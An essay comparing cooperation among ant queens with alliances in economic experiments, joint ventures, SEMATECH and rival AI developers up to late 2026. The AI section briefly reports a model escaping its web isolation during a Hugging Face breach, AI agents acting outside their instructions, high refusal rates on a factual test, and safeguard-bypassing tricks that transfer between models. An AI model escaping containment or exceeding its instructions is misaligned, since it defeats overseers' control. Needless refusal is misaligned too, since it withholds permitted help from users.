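In the desert harvester *Messor pergandei*, accepting partners at the start and sparing them later do not always go together, unlike in the California species. Cahan, Helms and Rissing (1998), in *An abrupt transition in colony founding behaviour in the ant Messor pergandei*, dug up founding nests at 19 sites along 200 kilometres from south-central California to western Arizona. Queens in the west founded alone, while over 90 per cent of those in the east were in groups. The change occurred over only about 8.5 kilometres.

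Laboratory trials showed that these habits depend on the queens themselves as well as on where they live. Most queens from sites well west of the change fought when researchers put them together, while eastern queens did not. Queens from the zone between were usually tolerant and readily shared nests in an arena, yet at one such site 92 per cent founded colonies alone in the wild, perhaps because they seldom met other queens to join.

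Cahan and colleagues argued that selection keeps the boundary sharp. If neither habit had an advantage, interbreeding would blur it over time, according to the formula

$$w = 2.5\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

where *w* is the width of the zone, *σ* is the typical distance that ants move in a generation, and *T* is the number of generations since the two kinds met. Assuming that ants move between 0.25 and 2 kilometres, a zone this narrow would be at most about 190 generations old, or 1,900 years. The researchers thought that implausible, because the local climate has changed little for 8,000 years. They estimated that a disadvantage of about 4 per cent for genes that cross the boundary would be enough to maintain it.

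The argument depends on how far the ants move each generation, which nobody had measured in this species. If they moved only 100 metres, the same formula would allow a boundary some 12,000 years old with no selection. Such short moves are unlikely, because these ants mate in the air at least 20 metres up, where wind can carry them.

At that time, Cahan and colleagues believed that every mature colony of the species had one queen, and they used this to dismiss the possibility that upbringing produced the difference. Helms and Helms Cahan (2012), in *Large-scale regional variation in cooperation and conflict among queens*, found three social systems in different regions, arising from what queens do at two separate points in the life cycle. *Meathead queens*, by Bespalova and Helms, describes these systems. In some populations queens start colonies alone, in some they cooperate until shortly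 after workers emerge and then fight to the death, and in some they cooperate for life. The paper links the lethal fighting to larger heads.

The difference in body build suggests that the fighting populations have fought for a long time, and that their queens are not just reacting to a bad year. Helms and Helms Cahan think the three systems may have evolved in isolated populations that later spread until they met. If so, queens in a given place may fight or share partly because of where their ancestors came from, whether or not that behavior suits the place now.

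### Crowding, drought and the world map

Joint founding is associated with crowding in the California harvester ant, but with lower rainfall and sparser colonies in *Messor pergandei*. Cahan (2001), in *Ecological variation across a transition in colony-founding behavior*, also found less vegetation where *M. pergandei* queens found colonies together, which fits the idea that a larger workforce helps mainly by finding food. Conditions varied far more from year to year than between the two regions, so a survey in a single season could easily mislead. This comparison covers only how queens found colonies. Haney's summary of work on where queens of this species stay together for life lists no clear environmental difference between the areas.

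Haney finds that lasting associations of unrelated queens occur mostly in deserts and temperate regions, often where colonies are dense. Four of the species are known or thought to raid. Each pattern has exceptions, including several tropical species. Ants from dry parts of the United States are over-represented, partly because biologists have studied them most.

A much larger survey, announced on UNIL's *New paper in PNAS!* (2026), compared the reproductive structure, colony size and worker types of 3,299 ant species around the world. These traits varied strongly with habitat type, and temperature and seasonality appeared to play a part. But a comparison across species cannot explain why two populations of the same species differ when they live 50 kilometres apart in the same climate. Reproductive structure is also a broad trait, and most ants with several queens per colony probably acquired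 them by taking back daughters, who are kin.

### Causes and correlates

Few of the features that accompany lasting associations have had an experimental test, and the tests that exist establish different things.

| Feature of lasting associations | Evidence | Cause or correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers accept a second queen | De Gasperin and colleagues changed the workers' genes and colonies merged more often | Cause, shown for merging colonies in one species |
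| Queens refrain from attacking once workers emerge | Populations of *Messor pergandei* differ in exactly this | Immediate cause, but its origin is unsettled |
| A partner raises survival after workers emerge | Ostwald and colleagues varied the number of queens | Company causes the survival, but its link to tolerance is a correlate |
| Queens save energy in company | Clark and colleagues found the same saving in both populations | Real benefit, but no difference between populations |
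| A particular supergene version in *P. californicus* | Errbii and colleagues compared one population of each type | Correlate |
| Crowded colonies | Shaffer and colleagues compared two sites, and Cahan found the reverse in another species | Correlate |
| Dry or poor land | Haney and Cahan compared places | Correlate |
| Queens who forage | Five species on Haney's list, but not *Atta texana* | Correlate |
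| Fair division of offspring | Haney traced mothers in shared colonies | Correlate, and possibly a result of lasting |

The third row matters most for why associations end, and researchers could test it properly by letting groups of queens raise workers, then removing all but one queen from half of the colonies and comparing how the two halves fared. They would have to remove the queens without harming the workers, many of which died when Bartz and Hölldobler's honeypot colonies lost their surplus queens. If usefulness decides whether queens fight, losing partners should do great harm to colonies at Pine Valley and in the *Messor* populations whose queens stay together for life, but little harm in the *Messor* populations whose queens fight. Equal harm in both kinds of population would suggest that ancestry or the workers' genes decide it instead.

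## Alliances among people and among firms: experiments and records

Economists have run experiments that put people in roughly the queens' position. Two players join forces against a third and, if they win, must divide the prize. The experimenter can control how much a partner is worth and when the enemy disappears, which nobody has managed in an ant nest. Partnerships between competing firms provide less controlled evidence, but they involve real money at stake over years.

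### The alliance puzzle

Most of these experiments use a lottery contest. Each player spends tokens on effort and loses them whatever the outcome, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the tokens spent. When A and B are allied against C, the alliance's chance is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{x_A + x_B}{x_A + x_B + x_C}$$

where each *x* is one player's effort. Suppose the prize is 450 tokens and the allies will split it equally. C has 450 to gain and each ally only 225, and each ally would rather leave the spending to the other. If all three care only about their own tokens, A and B together spend 50, C spends 100, and the alliance wins one time in three.

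Suppose that after beating C the allies must fight a second lottery contest against each other for the whole 450. Each will spend 112.5 and win half the time, so beating C is worth 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 to each, half as much as before, and they spend even less against C. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for three players who each fight for themselves.

| Arrangement | Effort of A and B together | Effort of C | Expected gain for A or B | Expected gain for C |
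|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies split the prize equally | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Allies fight each other for the prize | 18 | 72 | 13.5 | 288 |
| No alliance | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An ally who expects to split the prize peacefully does no better than a player with no ally, and an ally who expects to fight over it does much worse. The alliance benefits its opponent instead. Economists call this the alliance puzzle because people and countries often form alliances anyway.

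The puzzle doesn't apply to ant queens because a second queen can more than double a colony's chance of success, whereas in the lottery contest the allies' tokens are just added together. The experiments therefore can't explain why rivals ally, but they show how allies behave once they share an enemy and a prize.

### Fighting beside a future opponent

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, compared allies who knew they would split the prize with allies who knew they would have to fight for it, and former allies with pairs who had never been allied. Former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and the prospect of that fight reduced what they spent against the outsider. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies together spent only half as much as their lone opponent even when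 they were going to share the prize peacefully. The first row of the table shows this ratio.

These results are somewhat uncertain. In a 2010 version of the study, in which 240 students played 12 rounds each, Ke and colleagues found neither effect. Each ally spent about 16 per cent of the prize and the lone opponent about 31 per cent, so the two sides spent nearly the same in total. Expecting a fight made no significant difference to the allies' effort, and former allies fought about as hard as strangers. But only 24 students played as strangers, too few to detect a modest difference.

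Having fought on the same side did not make allies gentler with each other overall in either version, although in the 2010 version 37.5 per cent of former allies said afterwards that they had tried to keep spending low for both players' sake, compared with 17 per cent of strangers. In the early rounds, however, players whose partner had spent heavily against the outsider spent more against that partner in the final, having seen what kind of opponent they were about to face.

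### When allies can choose peace

These players had no choice about the final fight, but the allies in a later experiment could avoid it. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath 2013, published in 2015), 282 students in Munich played 24 rounds for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros, with new partners drawn at random from a small group each round. Two allies who had beaten the outsider each chose whether to split the prize or compete for all of it. If only one chose to compete, a contest followed nine times in ten.

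A player who cares only about money should never choose to fight, because sharing equally is worth 225 and fighting is worth 112.5. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In one condition the peaceful split was 70 to 30, and the players learned who would get less only after they had won. In two others, the allies had to say beforehand whether they intended to share, either privately to the experimenters or publicly, but they could change their minds.

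| Condition | Winning alliances that fought internally |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 24.0 per cent |
| Split of 70 to 30 | 54.5 per cent |
| Equal split, private statement of intent | 27.5 per cent |
| Equal split, public statement of intent | 25.4 per cent |

Unequal terms more than doubled the fighting, although the smaller share, 30 per cent of the prize, was worth 135 tokens and a fight should yield only 112.5. Fights actually yielded even less. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each on the final contest, so a player with an even chance could expect about 225 − 165 = 60. Players offered the small share were evidently willing to accept a lower expected return rather than see a partner get more than twice as much as they did. Ke and colleagues explain this with an evolutionary argument, in which doing better than one's rivals matters more than doing well. When allies expected an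 unequal split, each also spent about 17 tokens less against the outsider, from a base of about 54.

Promises made no measurable difference to how often allies fought. In the public condition, 89 per cent of statements were promises to share, compared with 81 per cent in private. Of the players who broke their public announcements, 69 per cent had promised to share but chose to fight. But players whose partners had publicly announced that they would fight spent about 31 fewer tokens against the common enemy.

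The more a player had spent against the outsider compared with the partner, the more likely that player was to choose to fight the partner, and large gaps in spending made the fight more intense. Ke and colleagues suggest that these players felt entitled to the prize, wanted to punish a slacker or were trying to recover what they had spent. Among fire ants, by contrast, the queen who has used more of her reserves is usually the one who dies.

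On equal terms, about three-quarters of winning alliances shared the prize, whereas fire ant pairs that reach worker emergence almost always end with one queen killing the other. The comparison somewhat overstates how cooperative people are, because the experimenters guaranteed the split once both players had agreed to it. The result is still striking, because the enemy was beaten, the partner was no longer useful, and the allies therefore had every reason the theory recognises to get rid of each other.

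Defeating the outsider removed the threat and the partner's usefulness at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change ends an alliance. In a better test, some winning pairs would then face a second outsider they could beat only together, and others would face one against whom a partner was no help. If danger alone held allies together, both kinds of pair would stay allied.

### Who wants an ally

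In a newer experiment, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013, *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*) let players choose whether to form an alliance. Allies who had chosen each other coped better with the temptation to free-ride than allies paired by the experimenters. But the players most willing to spend preferred to stand alone, and when they had to join an alliance anyway, they spent even more and their partners spent less. Herbst and colleagues conclude that weakly motivated players gain most from an alliance because they can rely on a strong partner's effort. This resembles the conflict between a resident queen and a newcomer, where the partner who would add most to the nest has the least reason to share it.

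A common enemy may also make people more willing to fight. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let two sides choose between a contest and a safe alternative. Players stood to gain the same amount of money from fighting whether they entered alone or in pairs, but they chose conflict more often as part of a group.

Loyalty to the group explains less about how hard people fight than one might expect. For *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025), researchers replaced either a player's teammates or the opponents with the recorded choices of earlier players, so that the player had no real teammates to help or no real opponents to beat. This made no overall difference to how hard people fought, and having real teammates made players more concerned with their own payoff. The results suggest that allies think about their own share from the start of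 a contest.

### Joint ventures between competitors

A joint venture is a business that two or more firms set up and own together. Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied joint ventures in the electronics industry using event history analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers a venture's risk of ending at each age. Ventures whose partners also competed with each other outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive. This matches the findings on ants, in which the most similar queens are the ones that fight.

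They also found that the risk of failure peaks in the middle of a venture's life and then declines. This pattern could arise if partners stay until they have what they came for, or if firms dislike abandoning a new investment, so that even bad ventures survive their first years. Either way, the peak is an average over many ventures, so it is a much weaker guide to when a particular alliance will end than the arrival of the first workers in an ant nest.

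Dyer and Powell's *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures* also reports this pattern, based on interviews with participants in 18 research ventures with uses in the car industry. A US government programme provided about half of the ventures' money. Participants thought that ventures containing direct competitors did worse, because the members trusted each other less and shared less information. Dyer and Powell add that such ventures may turn out either very badly or very well. The findings rest on the impressions of people involved in a small number of projects, and members of the same venture sometimes disagreed about whether it had succeeded.

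The number of partners affects how long competitors stay in a joint venture. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes in Joint Ventures*, surveyed Spanish firms about ventures that the press had reported between 1986 and 1992, and asked whether each firm still had its stake in February 2002. In ventures with two or three partners, firms left sooner if all the partners came from the same industry. With four or more partners, this was no longer true. By their estimates, each extra partner lowered the risk that a firm would leave by about 7.5 per cent when all were competitors and raised it by about 6 per cent when they were not. Where the competitors also marketed their products through the venture, each extra partner lowered the risk by about 25 per cent.

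Their explanation resembles the arithmetic of the two queens. Competitors pool similar resources to reach a size that none has alone. A firm can often grow enough to replace one partner, but it can hardly replace five, so it loses more by leaving a large venture. In a fire ant nest, by contrast, one queen can replace any number of partners once workers have emerged. The finding comes from 82 usable answers to 609 questionnaires, so the threshold of four partners is rough.

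### Learning races

Some firms form alliances to learn from each other, and such an alliance may end once one partner has learned enough. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish private benefits, which a single firm can gain by applying what it has learned in its own business, from common benefits, which go to all the partners and only while the alliance operates. A firm whose private benefits are large compared with the common ones has reason to learn as fast as it can and then leave.

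Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two firms pays 3 a month to take part, receives 2 a month in common benefits, and gains another 4 a month while it is still learning, for a net gain of 3. If the faster firm finishes learning after 12 months, it would lose 1 a month by staying, so it leaves. A slower firm that needed 20 months loses eight months of gains, worth 24 in total. If the common benefits were 5 a month, the faster firm would still gain 2 a month after it finished learning, so it would stay.

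Here, too, the alliance ends when a partner stops being useful, whether or not any outside threat has changed. Ant queens lose their value to one another at about the same time, but in a learning race one firm finishes learning while the slower firm still needs it and would gladly continue.

Both firms can foresee this, so each has a reason to teach less than it learns. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) describes how a firm that shares openly leaves itself open to exploitation by its partners, and if they do exploit it, the alliance produces less knowledge for everyone. A queen would face the same trade-off if saving her reserves raised her odds in the final fight.

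There is more theory about learning races than measurement of them. In *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, Inkpen (2000) objects that Khanna and colleagues rely on simple economic models that have little to do with how managers run alliances. Managers renegotiate, start new projects together and give a partner fresh reasons to stay, and the invented example includes none of this.

### SEMATECH

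The best-known alliance of similar firms against a common rival is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, a year after Japanese firms overtook them in world chip sales. The founders, which together made most of the chips produced in the United States, were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. A 1984 law had reduced the risk that joint research would break competition law.

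Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of 1 million dollars a year and a maximum of 15 million, and the federal government added about 100 million a year. The members also lent engineers, who spent between six months and two and a half years at a shared plant in Austin, Texas, and then returned to their companies with what they had learned. The consortium worked on manufacturing methods but did not design or sell chips, and its members went on competing in the market.

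The members were direct rivals and were reluctant from the start to reveal their production processes, so the consortium turned to a problem they had in common, the quality of the equipment they all bought. It paid American toolmakers to improve their machines and tested the results. The consortium thus moved from cooperation between similar firms to cooperation between firms with different jobs, which should last longer if alliances end when partners can replace each other.

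LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, partly because they disliked its shift in spending towards equipment suppliers. They stopped paying and went back to working alone. By then competition from Japan was weakening, and in 1993 American firms regained the largest share of world sales. How much SEMATECH contributed to this recovery is disputed, because American firms had also moved from memory chips into processors, and Korean producers were taking memory sales from Japan.

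The consortium continued after its members no longer faced a common enemy, which suggests that something else also held them together. Its board decided in 1994 to do without federal money, which ended in 1996, and most of the founders stayed and paid for the work themselves. In 1998 it opened a new international branch to chipmakers from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, including some of the members' rivals.

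In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending, as a share of sales, at SEMATECH's member firms and at other American chipmakers before and after the consortium began. They estimated that membership led the firms to cut their total research spending by about 300 million dollars a year. If SEMATECH had mainly committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their spending should have risen. The fall suggests that they were sharing results and no longer paying separately for the same work. Firms that save money through a partnership have a reason to keep it after the danger that prompted it has passed.

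One objection to the estimate is that firms chose whether to join, so the members may have been about to cut research anyway. The estimate also shows how hard it is to detect partners who hold back. The chipmakers spent less in a group than alone, as fire ant queens do, but spending figures alone cannot show whether they were holding back or only cutting duplicate work, which would have given them as much research for less money.

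The members also had nothing to fight over at the end, because the consortium produced knowledge that they could all use at once without leaving less for the others. They competed for customers outside the consortium, and had never stopped doing so. A mature ant colony, by contrast, produces a limited number of young queens and males, and each one that carries a rival's genes is one fewer of a queen's own.

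### Partnerships that end without a fight

Business partnerships mostly end by sale or closure. Of the 82 Spanish stakes that Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal followed, 54 had ended by 2002. In 24 cases the partners dissolved the venture, in 25 the firm holding the stake sold it to a partner or an outsider, and in five it bought out all its partners.

Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*, found much the same in 355 Japanese stakes in American manufacturers. Japanese firms were more likely to sell their stakes in joint ventures than to sell subsidiaries they owned outright, but they were no more likely to close joint ventures down. The researchers therefore warn that a joint venture's short life does not prove that it failed.

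A sale may even be what the partners hoped for. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* describes a venture as an option, a cheap way to try out a new business before committing to it. If the business shows promise, one partner buys it and the other leaves with a profit. As with queens, the partnership ends when one side no longer needs the other, but a queen cannot sell her share of a colony, because the only return that counts for her is offspring.

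Counting ended alliances is therefore a poor test of whether firms behave like ants. Park and Russo separated failures from cases in which one partner acquired the venture, and the ant model's fourth claim, that one member takes everything, concerns only the acquisitions. Five of the 54 Spanish endings clearly fit that claim. Some of the 25 sales must fit too, since the buyer was sometimes a partner, but in those cases the other partner was paid.

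## The record of cooperation among rival AI developers

The large AI developers have cooperated, or promised to, in at least seven ways since 2018, and none of these arrangements has ended in conflict. This is weak evidence against the ant model, because five of the seven began in or after the summer of 2025 and none of the dangers that prompted them has passed. However, observers can already see what each partner adds and what it could do without the others. Among the queens, these factors mattered more than whether a danger had passed.

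### A promise to help the winner

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its charter of April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building it would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

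Hamilton's rule implies that an ant queen could not evolve to keep such a promise to an unrelated partner. If OpenAI kept its promise, that would be stronger evidence against the ant model than any amount of joint research.

The promise in OpenAI's charter is loose enough that the company may never have to keep it. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close to success and shares its values, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It doesn't cover the situation in 2026, when several companies are close together and each might expect the others to stand aside.

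A rival could also fail the test on values. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on why his company approaches strict safety guardrails differently from Anthropic. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Two companies that disagree about this could each decide that the other does not qualify for help.

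OpenAI was still publishing the charter in 2025, but it has not acted on the promise. It has not announced that any rival meets the condition, and it kept competing with Anthropic and Google throughout 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for research on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The danger they named was that their own products could be misused or fail, for example in cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons.

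Each member of the Frontier Model Forum studies the safety of its own models, and can learn from the other members what has gone wrong with theirs. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on another's, so a developer that hears about it early can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

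The Forum and several charitable donors started a fund for safety research in 2023 with a little over 10 million dollars, less than one large chipmaker could owe SEMATECH in a single year. The small sum doesn't prove that the AI companies are contributing little, because their main contribution is information, and nobody outside the Forum can tell how much of it they withhold.

Membership in the Forum is voluntary. A company that left would lose the other members' future warnings but keep everything it had already learned. The faster firm in a learning race is in the same position, but Forum members keep finding new weaknesses to learn about, so there is no obvious point at which a member has learned enough. The Forum was still operating in 2026.

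### Two rivals test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help simulated users with harmful requests.

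Each company could test its own models without the other, though a rival's testers bring different tests and a motive to find faults that a company's own staff might miss. Each could also have bought ordinary access to the other's models, but only the partner could provide access with relaxed safeguards.

No outside enemy prompted the exercise, and the two companies needed no terms for leaving because it ended when both published. A single exchange gives neither partner much chance to exploit the other. Each could see roughly what it was getting before it released anything, which may be why two close competitors agreed to it.

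### Shared standards with no enemy

In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block each handed a project to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving AI coding agents instructions about a software project. Block contributed an agent called goose. Google and Microsoft were among the foundation's first members.

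The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to do this. If every developer had its own way of connecting to tools, five developers and 1,000 tools would need 5,000 separate connections. With one shared standard, each developer and each tool would support it once, for a total of 1,005 implementations. Each company could have kept its own standard, but tool makers would have had less reason to support it.

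This arrangement counts against the ant model's first claim, that similar rivals cooperate because of a shared danger, since these companies did so with no apparent danger. The companies also become more useful to one another over time, because a standard becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The code is open, so any company can stop using the standards or make its own version, but it would then have to persuade thousands of tool makers to follow. The foundation is about a year old and still holds the standards.

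OpenAI has since backed another project of this type. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. It is meant to produce evidence that can be reused when different organisations build the models, the infrastructure and the applications. If the theory is right, Appia should be more stable than an agreement among model developers alone, because these partners do different jobs.

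### Pooling evidence about copying

Adversarial distillation is more like the threat that ant queens face, because the companies accused of it are young rivals in the same business, like the colonies that raid a new nest. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

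The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also generate. A copier is therefore easier to recognise by the links between its accounts than by any single account. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer must link 30 accounts before it can be confident it has found a copying network, and the copier runs 20 accounts at each of three developers. None of the three could be confident alone, but together they could link 60 accounts.

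Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum. Each company contributes what it can see of its own customers. Anthropic's count shows that a developer can detect large campaigns on its own, so the partners' information probably helps most with copiers who spread their accounts thinly or move from one company to another.

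This information does not become redundant as an ant queen's stored food does, because only OpenAI can see who is using OpenAI's models. The partners should therefore stay useful to one another for as long as the copying continues. If copying stopped, the danger and the partners' usefulness would disappear together, so the end of the alliance would not show which of the two had kept them cooperating. A better test would come if one member found a defence that worked without the others' information. If usefulness is what keeps the partners cooperating, that member should lose interest even while the others were still being copied.

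Members have a reason to withhold information, because a copier that one developer blocks without telling the others may move on to a competitor, which then loses part of its lead. Uncertainty about competition law also limits what the companies share, which makes it hard to tell legal caution from selfishness. No public evidence shows that any member has withheld information to gain an advantage, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one had. The arrangement, which was eight months old in December 2026, has no published terms for leaving. Copying is hard to prevent while companies sell access to their models, so the danger is unlikely to pass soon.

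### The planned standards authority

In the second half of 2026, the leading developers tried to agree on something more demanding, a common body that would test their models and might delay them. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States lead a body to examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary.

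His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

The government was interested at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), published six days after Hassabis's proposal became news, reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would check models with advice from the industry. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a White House meeting in early August between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The government kept its rulebook for frontier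 models private, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. They were like an ant queen outside a nest whose residents already have as many partners as they want.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called for the leading firms to slow AI development. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. By then companies were reporting more and more cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions.

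Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

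Nine days later the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no longer included government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A draft White House order that would have provided it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. The three then decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives their target as the end of 2026 or early 2027.

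According to Stan, the Authority is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. Unless a law required developers to join and a government agency backed it, the Authority would lack the two features that give FINRA its force.

#### Why enforcement matters

Each founder could test its own models without an Authority. But testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each member therefore contributes its own restraint, which nobody else can supply.

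Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equal developers each expect to earn 50. Testing costs 5. If only one tests, it loses 10 of its earnings to the other. A serious accident at either company would cost each 30, because customers would distrust both. The chance of an accident is 0.5 if neither tests, 0.3 if one does and 0.1 if both do. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
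|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 42 | 26 |
| The developer skips testing | 51 | 35 |

Both companies do better if both test than if neither does (42 against 35), but each gains 9 by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip. If an authority could fine a company more than 9 for skipping, each would do better by testing, whatever the other did. An authority that can only publish standards doesn't change these payoffs, unless a bad reputation hurts a company about as much as the fine would.

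The example also indicates that such an alliance would become fragile if one developer built a lead that the others could not close. A developer needs a rival's restraint mainly while that rival is close enough to take its customers, so the leader would have less to gain from the others' delays and more to lose from its own. Such a lead is the closest parallel in the AI industry to worker emergence, and it could develop while the danger of accidents was still growing.

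#### Who stayed outside

Meta and Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, did not join the three founders. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. The evidence about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is less direct. AFP names him in *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) as one of the advisers behind Trump's support for unfettered development, and Rugaber and colleagues report that both he and Zuckerberg played down fears of runaway AI. Both men stressed that each company was responsible for its own products.

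Their interests may explain this as well as their opinions do. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer and earns more when they build faster. A joint slowdown also tends to preserve the current ranking, which suits the leading companies, and a developer trying to catch up gives up more by agreeing to it. In Herbst and colleagues' contests, weakly motivated players could rely on a strong ally's spending, but a weaker partner in a slowdown has nothing to free-ride on, because each partner's contribution is its own restraint.

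The Authority had apparently not launched by 6 December 2026, though its founders' deadline had not yet passed. The founders have published no terms for leaving it. Its first serious test would come when it asked a founder to hold back a model that was ahead of the others, because that founder would then have the most to lose by obeying.

### The accord at the White House

On 29 September, five days after the plan for the Authority became public, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a different agreement in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which include both companies whose chiefs had resisted the Authority. Basu describes the one-page text as deliberately light-touch and as a response to the most alarming series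 of AI safety failures so far.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the accord's four recommendations. Each developer should have strong internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an external auditor should check that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the arrangement. The companies' representatives will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

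The signatories gave up little, since the six companies already followed several of these practices. Those practices had not always been enough. In August OpenAI disclosed that a model involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had got past the mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

In the text of the accord, the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Deutscher. Trump, however, told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company that follows the accord monitors itself and pays an auditor, and it could do both without the other five. In terms of the ant model, the partners add almost nothing to one another's chances, so they have little reason to stay together and little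 to exploit.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and no penalty for leaving is known. The only pressure comes from a vague reference to future laws or regulations, which Basu reads as preserving the option of a tougher federal system. That threat was faint, because Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

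The Authority's three founders first asked for federal oversight and dropped the request only when the White House order stalled. On 23 September, as Stan notes, Altman also told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. This history does not fit well with the idea that the companies allied against regulation, as young ant colonies might against a mature one. Meta and Nvidia fit that idea better, since their chiefs preferred to leave safety to each company.

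The accord was still active in early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials had met all the signatories, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI, which it now owns. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on a White House announcement from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the companies committed to minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an external auditor. If they meet that date, the accord will cover part of what the Authority was supposed to do. The Authority's founders would then have to decide whether they still needed a stricter body that their rivals had not joined.

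### Hostile acts in the same months

The same companies were meanwhile working against one another. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

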